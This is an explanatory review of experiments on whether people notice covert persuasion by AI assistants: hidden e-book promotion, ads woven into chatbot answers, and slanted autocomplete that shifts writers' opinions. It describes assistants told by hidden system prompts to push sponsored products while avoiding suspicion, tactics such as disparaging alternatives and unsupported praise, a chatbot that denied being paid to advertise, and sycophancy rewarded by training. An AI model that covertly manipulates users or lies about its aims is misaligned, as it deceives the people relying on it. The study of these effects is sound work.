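# Can human readers detect subtle persuasion in AI assistant answers?

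## What it means to notice persuasion, and how studies measure it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, recommend products and help people write. Their answers can favour one side without stating anything false, and researchers have run experiments to find out whether readers notice. The results matter to people who use assistants and to AI developers, who rely on human judges to spot bad outputs when they train and supervise these systems.

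Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to compare two imaginary hotels, the Alder and the Birch. A fair answer might read:

> The Birch costs €105 a night and has a guest rating of 4.4 out of 5. It is a fifteen-minute walk from the station, and some guests find the rooms small. The Alder costs €120 and has a rating of 4.2. It is ten minutes from the station, and some guests complain of street noise.

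A slanted answer might read:

> The Alder is an easy ten-minute stroll from the station, and guests give it a healthy 4.2 out of 5. There is also the Birch, though it is fifteen minutes away and some guests find the rooms cramped.

Every fact in the second answer is accurate if the first answer is. But the second leaves out both prices, the Birch's better rating and the noise at the Alder. It puts the Alder first, dwells on its good points and gives only drawbacks for the Birch. Its wording also favours the Alder ("stroll", "healthy", "though", "cramped"). A careful reader could notice the slanted wording from the answer alone. The omissions are harder to notice, because the traveller would have to look up the prices to learn that the Birch is cheaper.

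Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, produced slanted hotel advice in much this way. They instructed the model behind a trip-planning assistant to describe one real Paris hotel warmly, in two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. The favoured hotel had a lower Google rating and a higher price, and participants could have checked both facts.

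Such answers come from a large language model (LLM), which writes by predicting what text should come next. The company that runs an assistant usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and is normally hidden from the user. Experimenters can therefore change what an assistant favors without changing the interface. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where people chose an e-book with an assistant's help. In one system prompt, they told the model to ignore the tag that marked some books as sponsored. In another, they told it to make those books "significantly more attractive" than the rest and never to disclose why. In a third, they added that the model must not raise suspicion and should therefore keep its descriptions similar in length.

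### Slant, persuasion and manipulation

Slant is favouring one side through selection, emphasis or wording, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is communication meant to change what a person believes, wants or does. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or bypassing the person's judgement.

Persuasion differs from slant in having an aim, and it can be hard to say whether an LLM has one. Developers train many assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model toward answers that human raters prefer. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, point out that this can inadvertently reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The resulting slant is regular and earned the model better ratings, even though nobody instructed it to win the user over. *Strengthening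 the EU AI Act* (2023) takes up a definition on which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. By this definition, a chance slant is incidental, and a model that plans its way to a sale is persuading. A sycophantic assistant is harder to classify, because its slant is systematic but an outsider can't readily tell whether any planning lies behind it. "Slant" is the safer word in that case. The reader may see the same sentences either way, and so can be right that an answer is slanted but wrong about why.

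Philosophers have had more trouble separating persuasion from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion. A rational persuader has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons that the other person can scrutinise, while a manipulator circumvents that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. The study defines deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

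Suppose a health insurer secretly instructs its assistant to get users to exercise, and the assistant does so using only accurate medical evidence. Users don't know its aim, but the reasons it gives them are good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses a fitness coach to make a related argument that the distinction between rational and manipulative persuasion is sound in theory but hard to maintain in practice, because many real interactions mix the two.

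One popular test for manipulation is whether the influence is hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) presents the objection that this test is both too broad and too narrow. If an influence counts as hidden whenever the reader doesn't know an AI wrote the text, then all undeclared AI writing that influences anyone is manipulative, however harmless. But an open guilt trip hides nothing and can still push a person into acting against their considered view. This is why the definition above has two halves. The insurer's assistant meets the first half, so it manipulates its users even if they end up healthier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that rational persuasion can also do harm, so classifying an influence as manipulation or rational persuasion doesn't settle whether the reader ended up worse off.

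### Four things to measure

Experimenters can test whether a reader was persuaded, noticed bias, noticed being influenced, or could identify what the assistant was promoting. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Movement is a change in belief or behaviour, and to measure it researchers need to know what would have happened without the persuasion. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, a computer randomly picked one book in five to be sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Smith and colleagues had participants rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and compared two groups. The choice of comparison group changes what is measured. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that themselves favoured one side, so the difference between groups is what a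 conversation adds to slanted reading, which is probably less than the whole effect of the slant. The same researchers found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict how far people moved, so researchers can't judge the effect from the text alone.

Readers notice bias when they report a lean in the answer or the assistant, and they notice influence when they report a change in their own view or choice. Someone may see that an assistant favours one hotel but feel sure that this didn't affect their booking. Reports of influence deserve particular caution. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that people may be mistaken when researchers ask whether they are aware of what a system is doing. Readers also can't observe what they would have thought after a fair answer, so reports of influence are most informative when paired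 with a before-and-after measurement.

The fourth outcome is a check on the second. A reader who suspects bias and names the right hotel has probably noticed it, but one who names the wrong hotel may just be suspicious by nature. Salvi and colleagues showed participants a list of every book from their session and asked which ones the assistant had favoured. Smith and colleagues asked an open question about what the assistant had been trying to achieve.

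Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people can go along with manipulative messages far more often than they flag them. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an assistant that followed a script of manipulative messages, and they could flag any message they thought was manipulative. They flagged 4.0% of the flattering messages and went along with the attached suggestion 77.0% of the time. When the assistant claimed human memories or sensations, they flagged 14.0% of the messages and complied 73.3% of the time. These compliance figures don't isolate the effect of each tactic, since some people would have accepted the same suggestion without it.

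### How the question changes the answer

An open question, such as "What do you think the assistant was trying to do?", doesn't suggest an answer to the reader. But it misses people who noticed that the assistant favored one side and didn't think it worth mentioning, and researchers have to decide whether a vague reply such as "it was trying to help me choose" counts as noticing. A button for flagging messages during the conversation can also miss people who noticed, because they have to judge that a message qualifies and interrupt the task to flag it. In the Poonsiriwong experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

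Everyone gives an answer on a rating scale, but no particular rating clearly counts as "noticing". In the Smith experiment, people who had talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, without being warned about it, rated how biased its advice was toward a particular conclusion. Their average rating was 4.30 on a seven-point scale, a little above the midpoint. That would be stronger evidence that they noticed if people typically rated a fair assistant 2 than if they rated it 4.

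A yes/no question after the task produces a simple percentage, but it also tells participants that bias was possible. Salvi and colleagues asked, "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations? Fewer than one in four said yes when the assistant was actively promoting sponsored books without disclosing it. However, 10.7% also said yes when the assistant described every book neutrally, as did 11.7% of those who used an ordinary search page with no assistant. People in the search group who said yes could not back up their suspicion, since 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Sponsored books did appear near the top in both the neutral-assistant and search groups, so the order was slightly biased. It is unclear from the experiment whether the question created these suspicions or prompted people to report ones they already had. All participants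 had also agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, which may have put some of them on guard.

The order of the questions matters for the same reason. Smith and colleagues asked about the assistant's goal after participants had rated the advice for bias, so the rating may have influenced the answers about the goal. Participants gave their second belief rating before both of these questions, so neither could have affected it.

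Scoring can change the result as much as wording. Salvi and colleagues mainly measure detection as the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored, and they give a zero to anyone who reported no bias. For undisclosed active promotion, the result is 17.9%, but it rises to 80.1% when counting only the participants in that group who reported bias.

The remaining method is to compare the slanted version of an answer with a fair one. Researchers can show a reader both versions side by side, which exposes omissions, though ordinary users never get that chance. More often, researchers give the slanted version to some readers and the fair one to others, then ask everyone the same question. Any suspicion that the question itself creates then appears in both groups, so researchers can detect it.

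### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Once there are fair answers in the experiment, readers can be wrong in two ways. They can miss a slanted answer, or they can flag a fair one, which is a false alarm. A flag on a slanted answer is a hit. The two rates are

$$H = \frac{\text{slanted answers flagged}}{\text{all slanted answers}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{fair answers flagged}}{\text{all fair answers}}.$$

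*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the same two ratios to a different judgement, whether a chat partner was an AI or a human. The researchers excluded "Not sure" responses when counting hits and false alarms. Such choices also matter in studies of slant, where "not sure" may be a reader's most honest answer.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d prime"):

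$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The idea behind the formula is that every answer leaves the reader with some impression of how slanted it is. Impressions of fair answers scatter around one average, and impressions of slanted answers scatter around another, usually higher, average with the same spread. The distance between the two averages is d′. The reader also has a threshold for suspicion and flags any answer that feels more slanted than that. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell the two kinds of answer apart, whatever the threshold is.

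In an invented example, a reader judges a batch of answers, gets a warning that the assistant may be biased, and then judges another batch.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers flagged (H) | 35% | 60% |
| Fair answers flagged (F) | 10% | 28% |
| z(H) | −0.385 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.583 |
| d′ | about 0.90 | about 0.84 |

The warned reader catches far more slanted answers but is no better at telling slanted from fair, since d′ fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The first row alone would make the warning look like a success. The reader catches more because their threshold for calling an answer slanted dropped from 1.28 standard deviations above the average fair answer to 0.58. Out of a hundred answers of each kind, the warned reader catches 25 more slanted ones and wrongly flags 18 more fair ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each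 error does and how rare slanted answers are.

The gap between the two rates can widen merely because a very trusting reader becomes more suspicious, so its growth from 25 points to 32 doesn't by itself show that the reader got better at detecting persuasion. If this reader had kept a d′ of 0.90 and lowered the threshold to the same place, the hit rate would have been about 62%, slightly more than the 60% in the table. The d′ calculation assumes two equally wide bell curves, so the raw rates are worth checking too.

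*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports d′ values of 0.77 and 0.27 for people telling GPT-5's responses from human ones in two versions of a Turing test. Much higher values are possible. Poonsiriwong and colleagues checked their own materials by having the two lead authors code the messages from a codebook, without seeing the script. Each found a manipulative tactic in 45 of 51 scripted messages and 2 of 99 neutral ones, which works out to a d′ of about 3.2. They had designed the study and were looking for exactly these tactics, so this result doesn't show how well users would do, but it does show that the messages contained detectable signs of manipulation.

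Misinformation research has already faced the problem of distinguishing better detection from greater general suspicion. In the Bad News game, players take the role of someone who produces misinformation, which is meant to help them recognise it later. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with the wrong mix of test items, a change in general suspicion alone could look like a benefit of the game. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game improved people's ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

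In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend showing participants both true and false items, measuring how well they tell them apart, and then looking at each kind separately to see where any change came from. If participants see only false items, researchers can't distinguish a person who is good at spotting falsehood from one who distrusts everything.

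Likewise, a study with no fair-answer group cannot measure how well readers tell slanted answers from fair ones. In the Smith experiment, every participant talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, so the bias ratings can show that one group was more suspicious than another, but not whether either group would have trusted a fair assistant more. Salvi and colleagues' neutral descriptions come closer to a fair-answer group, and the 10.7% of participants who reported bias in them can serve as a rough false-alarm rate.

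## Shopping experiments with hidden product promotion

Shopping suits the study of hidden influence because researchers can promote a product at random and then count how many people choose it. Salvi and colleagues did this in two linked experiments in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 e-book readers in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and picked one to receive afterwards. The books came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on the review site Goodreads, and their average price was $7.40. The researchers learned only after the study that they couldn't deliver e-books, so they paid each participant the price of the chosen book instead.

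### The five conditions

One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books per page, the first two sponsored. The other four groups talked to an assistant that showed five books at a time in a carousel, with the sponsored book first. The sponsored book was chosen at random, so on average it suited the request no better than the others.

The neutral assistant showed each book with its catalogue description. The persuading assistant wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to steer people strongly toward the sponsored book without admitting it. Its system prompt also included the line "Do not be afraid to be explicit", so this condition tested hard selling more than subtle persuasion.

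Another group used a persuading assistant whose sponsorship was disclosed. The researchers warned these people that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each one. The last group used a concealing assistant, which had instructions to promote the sponsored books while keeping users from suspecting anything.

Within each chat group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five leading models of the time, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). They ran the search, neutral and persuading conditions in January, and the labelled and concealing conditions about two weeks later, so comparisons between the two batches are not fully randomized. The researchers recruited and screened people the same way both times, so this matters little for a gap of 20 percentage points, but it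 is a reason for caution about a gap of five or six.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading assistant | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading assistant with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
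| Concealing assistant | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

### How far the assistants moved people

Chatting with an assistant made little difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 4.4 percentage points higher with the neutral assistant than with the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assistant promoted the sponsored books, the share was another 34.4 points higher.

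All five models could persuade users to choose sponsored books. With the persuading assistant, the share of users who chose one ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. No difference between models was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But each model had only about 80 users per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

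The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points (95% confidence interval from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8), which was not statistically significant either. They may have had no effect, or they may have removed over two-fifths of the increase caused by the selling. They didn't remove all of it, since people in this group still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than people with the neutral assistant. Other experiments have tested warnings in political conversations.

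It is unclear how far these results apply to other purchases. Every book in the catalogue came from a list of readers' favourites and the participants weren't spending their own money, so they had little to lose from a poor choice and little reason to be on their guard. Someone choosing a laptop or a loan might check the assistant's claims more carefully, or might know less about the product and rely on the assistant more. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed the most obvious way to check. The experiment probably understates the risk in one respect, because the sponsored books were picked at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote books that each customer was likely to want anyway.

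### Where noticing failed

People who answered no to the question about bias after the task have a detection score of zero. For the rest, the score is the share of the books they picked out as favoured that were really sponsored. A group's average is therefore roughly the proportion who reported bias multiplied by the accuracy of their picks. For the persuading assistant,

$$0.223 \times 0.801 \approx 0.179.$$

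The score is low mainly because most people did not notice any bias. The few who reported bias could usually name a book the assistant was promoting. Perfect picks from them would have raised the score only to 22.3%, whereas it would have been about 80% if everyone had reported bias and picked as accurately as they did. The score is lenient in that a person who names one sponsored book and misses three others still gets full marks.

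Some of the 22.3% who reported bias in the persuading assistant would have reported it in any assistant. If the neutral assistant's 10.7% is used as the false-alarm rate, d′ for the persuading assistant is about 0.48, meaning that people found it, on average, only about half a standard deviation more suspicious than the neutral one. For the concealing assistant, d′ is about 0.19, and the difference in reported bias from the neutral group could be due to chance. These figures are rough because the neutral assistant also put sponsored books first and each person judged only one assistant.

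The labelled condition has no such comparison, because nobody received the warning and then used a neutral assistant. It's therefore unclear how many of the 39.9% noticed the selling and how many just believed the warning. Their 87.3% accuracy is also easier to explain, because they could have picked the labelled books.

More surprisingly, about 60% of this group said they had noticed no bias, even though they had been warned and the labels were visible. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since it asked about "bias" and some people may not consider a promotion biased if the seller declares it.

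The question came only at the end, so it also can't show when a suspicion arose. Someone who spotted the sales pitch early, discounted it and then forgot it would count as having noticed nothing.

The published tables don't show whether people who reported bias were less likely to choose a sponsored book, but the totals give a minimum for how many people were steered without reporting it. Judging by the difference from the neutral assistant, the persuading assistant changed the choices of at least 34 people in 100, while only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were steered, another 12 in 100 were steered and reported nothing. The true number is probably higher, since some of the people who reported bias presumably chose another book.

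The shopping experience gave people no clue either. They rated their overall experience at 4.16 on a five-point scale with both the neutral and the persuading assistant, and they were about equally confident that their book was a good fit.

### What concealment cost

The concealing assistant was harder to notice than the persuading assistant, but it also sold less. The detection score fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, and the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, still well above the neutral assistant's 26.8%. Relative to the neutral assistant, concealment removed about 60% of the extra sales and about two-thirds of the extra reports of bias. A seller who only wants sales would do better with the persuading assistant, but concealment makes sense for a seller who would lose a lot by being caught.

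Two researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven tactics, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging one. Three language models then coded every conversation with a persuading or concealing assistant, and a tactic counted as present only if all three agreed. On 75 descriptions that the researchers had also coded by hand, the models' codes closely matched theirs.

The persuading assistant used superlatives and emotional language almost exclusively for sponsored books, 96 points more often than for other books. It also tied sponsored books to the user's stated tastes 65 points more often. It gave other books caveats and discouragement 55 points more often, and flat descriptions that offered no reason to be interested 42 points more often. The codebook's examples of discouragement include "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone".

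Little of this was plainly false. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. But the assistant also made plausible claims about a book's reception that nothing in the catalogue supported, such as that critics considered it a must-read. These were 43 points more common for sponsored books.

The concealing assistant toned most of this down. The gap in appeals to personal taste halved to 33 points, the gap in discouragement fell to 38, and the gap in flat descriptions almost disappeared, at 8. Although the researchers told it to keep all its descriptions similar in length, it still wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others, compared with 67 more for the persuading assistant. Differences in tactics and language, including length, statistically account for more than 90% of the gap in sales between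 the two assistants, so the concealing assistant seems to have sold less mainly because it promoted sponsored books less.

Discouraging customers from the alternatives predicted sales better than praise did. Conversations were 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the assistant discouraged people from every book except the sponsored one than when it treated all the books equally. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for appeals to personal taste. Superlatives showed no clear link with sales, but the assistant used them for nearly every sponsored book, so there were few sponsored books without them to compare. These results are correlations, because the models chose their tactics in response to each customer. The assistant may, for example, have used more discouragement with customers who were easily persuaded.

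If discouragement works this well, it may be partly because readers find it hard to recognise as selling. A caveat about a book sounds honest, and readers notice a dull description only when they see it beside a lively one. The slanted hotel answer in the previous section also used discouragement, mentioning only the Birch's drawbacks. AI summaries of product reviews can also sway buyers by emphasis, though they do so through positive framing.

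### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

To find out whether people really wanted the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues let them swap their book for $1 in cash. They offered only $1 because almost everyone in a pilot took the cash at $2. They then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Condition | Kept the book before the reveal | Kept the book after the reveal |
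|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral assistant | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading assistant | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading assistant with warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealing assistant | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences between conditions before the reveal could all be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the assistants created real conviction, because people who had only given in to a sales pitch should have been more willing to take the money. This is a fair argument that the persuasion was not wholly superficial. But roughly two-thirds of people in every condition gave up their book for a dollar, so few can have been strongly attached to the book, however they chose it.

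In the persuading-assistant group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the cash after the reveal, and five switched from the cash to their book. In the search-page group, 10 of about 133 switched to the cash and five switched to their book. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the reveal, although some of them had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored and so had no particular reason to reconsider.

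In the labelled condition, 23 of about 155 people took the cash after the reveal, even though they had known about the sponsorship all along. The researchers see this as a sign that people learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. They may have known that a book was sponsored without realising that the assistant was arguing for it.

### Advertisements inside everyday answers

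Shoppers expect someone to sell them something, but *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied advertisements in answers to ordinary requests. The researchers told 179 participants that the study was assessing a chatbot's personality. They asked each participant to spend about two minutes on each of four tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then three minutes using the chatbot however they liked. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Some participants used it without advertising. For the rest, software identified the conversation's topic, built a profile of the user and picked a relevant brand, which the model then worked into its answer. Half of this second group also saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement.

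Brands came up almost eight times in an average conversation, and 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, depending on the advertising group. Fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references and thought the answers drew on credible sources.

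The paper's introduction reports that 49% of participants did not notice any ads even with a disclosure. According to the detailed results, these were 29 people in the labelled groups who missed the "Sponsored" link. The figure therefore measures whether people saw the label, and some of the 29 may well have noticed the brands. Only a few people clicked the link to find out more.

Around 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising. One participant complained, "It LIED to me", because the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Users who check a suspicion by asking the assistant get their answer from the same model that was instructed to sell.

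Before the survey mentioned advertising, people who had used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and more helpful than people who had used it without advertisements did. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge answers from the smaller GPT-4o mini on 80 standard test tasks, and it scored the version with advertising lower in every category. Together, these results suggest that inserting advertisements can make answers worse without lowering users' ratings of the chatbot. They don't show that an AI judge is better than people at spotting advertisements, because the tasks and models differed.

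Tang and colleagues measured opinions and recognition, but did not test whether people later chose the advertised brands. Their chatbot advertised in every answer where the brand was even loosely relevant, which made the advertising easier to notice than an occasional mention would be.

### How ChatGPT presents advertising

Microsoft was already showing ads in its Bing chatbot when Tang and colleagues ran their study. OpenAI had once described advertising in chat as a last resort, but it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, the day Salvi and colleagues started their second experiment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme had reached 89 countries by October. According to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though many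 never see an ad.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes labelled advertisements that appear below the answer for users of the Free and Go plans. OpenAI doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or place them near topics such as health and politics. It chooses them partly based on what the user is discussing, and may also use past chats if personalisation is on. EconoTimes reports that a language model reads the conversation to nominate suitable advertisements. This system is separate from the model that writes the answer, which by default doesn't have access to the advertisements.

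In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". This arrangement is closer to the search page and the neutral assistant, which barely shifted people's choices, than to the assistant that promoted products. Its safety depends on OpenAI keeping the promise. User complaints would be a weak check on that, because people in the book experiment reported bias about as often with the neutral assistant as with the one that concealed its sales pitch. Salvi and colleagues propose that independent auditors inspect system prompts and model behaviour, which wouldn't rely on customers noticing anything.

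OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The nearest comparison in the book experiment is the persuading assistant with a warning and labels, where 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. But that assistant presented itself as a general guide to the catalogue, and people may be more wary of an agent they reached through an advertisement.

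## Slanted writing suggestions and summaries

People have less reason to expect persuasion from a writing tool than from a shopping assistant. When an assistant suggests how to finish a sentence, any slant appears in the user's own text, and the user decides whether to keep it. A slanted summary is also hard to spot, because people usually read a summary to avoid reading the original.

### The first co-writing experiment

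In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest wrote with an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word.

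For one group, the researchers secretly told the model to explain why social media is good, and for another, why it is bad. This instruction alone was too weak, because the model's suggestions followed the view of any writer who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges who labelled a sample of the suggestions found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side. Most real products would probably have a weaker slant.

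The suggestions changed what people wrote. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured. Haste explains part of this effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still about half as large among people who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

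The writers' opinions also shifted, but less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The difference in average opinion was 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 standard deviations the other way.

To measure whether people noticed the slant, Jakesch and colleagues asked them whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of people whose view the assistant supported disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. More than half of the opposed group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. People seem to notice slant more readily when it goes against them, but the study had no group with a fair assistant, so the opposed writers may have been quicker to call any unwelcome argument unbalanced.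 The question also combined balance and reasonableness, and someone could find an argument one-sided but sensible.

The split between supported and opposed writers is approximate. The researchers asked about people's earlier views only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position, so someone persuaded by the assistant could wrongly remember having always agreed with it. The researchers did find that the assistant had slightly shifted these recollections.

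About three-quarters of those with an assistant accepted at least one suggestion, but only 34% of the supported writers and 20% of the opposed writers agreed that the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. The survey doesn't establish this for opinions, because a rise from 35% to 45% requires only ten people in a hundred to have changed their answer, and more than that reported some influence. The experiment is better evidence that people didn't notice the slant than that they didn't notice its effect on them.

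### Half a point on a five-point scale

Four of the five researchers later ran two more experiments with newer models and 2,582 people in all, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). The journalist Eric Dolan describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

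In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

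On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided writers, and they also moved further than people who had read the list. So new arguments can't be the whole explanation, though the comparison is imperfect because a reader can skim a list once and forget it, while suggestions keep appearing and fit the sentence in progress.

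About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't randomly assigned to refuse, so researchers can't compare them directly with the unaided writers. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true here, the refusers probably started out further from the AI's position than the average writer, and the comparison would understate how far they moved. They had still seen the suggestions, and may have put some of the ideas into their own words.

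The second experiment measured change more directly, because the researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a liberal slant on some topics and a conservative slant on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" and received the suggestion that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward the position it suggested, while people without it did not.

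Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of people with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". As in 2023, the question combined two judgments, and the control group had no assistant, so there is no false-alarm rate. Still, few people objected to the suggestions, even though they argued for only one side.

Most participants also firmly denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Many of them may have been right, because an average shift of 0.45 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that 45 people in a hundred moved by one point and the other 55 didn't move. To show that people misjudged the influence on themselves, researchers would need to compare how far the deniers moved with how far everyone else did. The second experiment's earlier ratings make this comparison possible.

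Neither experiment followed people for long, so it's unclear whether the shift would last for weeks, or whether it would grow with daily use.

### Why telling people about the bias failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the suggestions if they knew about the slant, partly because similar notices had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither notice reduced the shift.

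Neither the abstract nor the press coverage gives the size of the warned groups or the margin of error, so the strength of this result can only be estimated roughly. The experiment needed at least four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, warning before and notice after), so the average group had at most about 274 people. The difference between two groups of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis uses the earlier ratings. The experiment would probably have detected a warning that removed most of the shift, but it could have missed one that removed a small part. Warnings have reduced persuasion in some other experiments, so the failure may be specific to co-writing or to the wording of these notices.

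Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations for the shift, which the experiments couldn't tell apart:

- **Cognitive dissonance.** People are uncomfortable when their opinion conflicts with something they have just written, so they adjust the opinion they report.
- **Self-perception.** People without a settled opinion work out what they think from what they wrote, much as an observer would.
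- **Biased scanning.** Writing brings one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are then easier to recall when the person forms an opinion.

All three could operate even if the writer didn't trust the assistant, which may be why the warnings failed. A warning gives people a reason to doubt the assistant's arguments, but by the end of the task those arguments may have become part of their own essay. Biased scanning also fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, because they still had to read them. The other two explanations fit only if those people wrote something more slanted than they otherwise would have.

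In the 2023 experiment, participants' writing already differed in the first sentence, and the gap stayed about the same throughout the post. If the assistant had won people over argument by argument, their sentences should have drifted gradually toward its side. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant changed how people formed and expressed an opinion, and didn't only give them information.

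Williams-Ceci suggests that a notice might work better if it appeared beside each biased suggestion as people write. Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his.

### Whether noticing protects people

The warnings described a bias people might not have noticed on their own. People who notice a bias unaided might resist it better, and earlier experiments on search engines provide some evidence on this.

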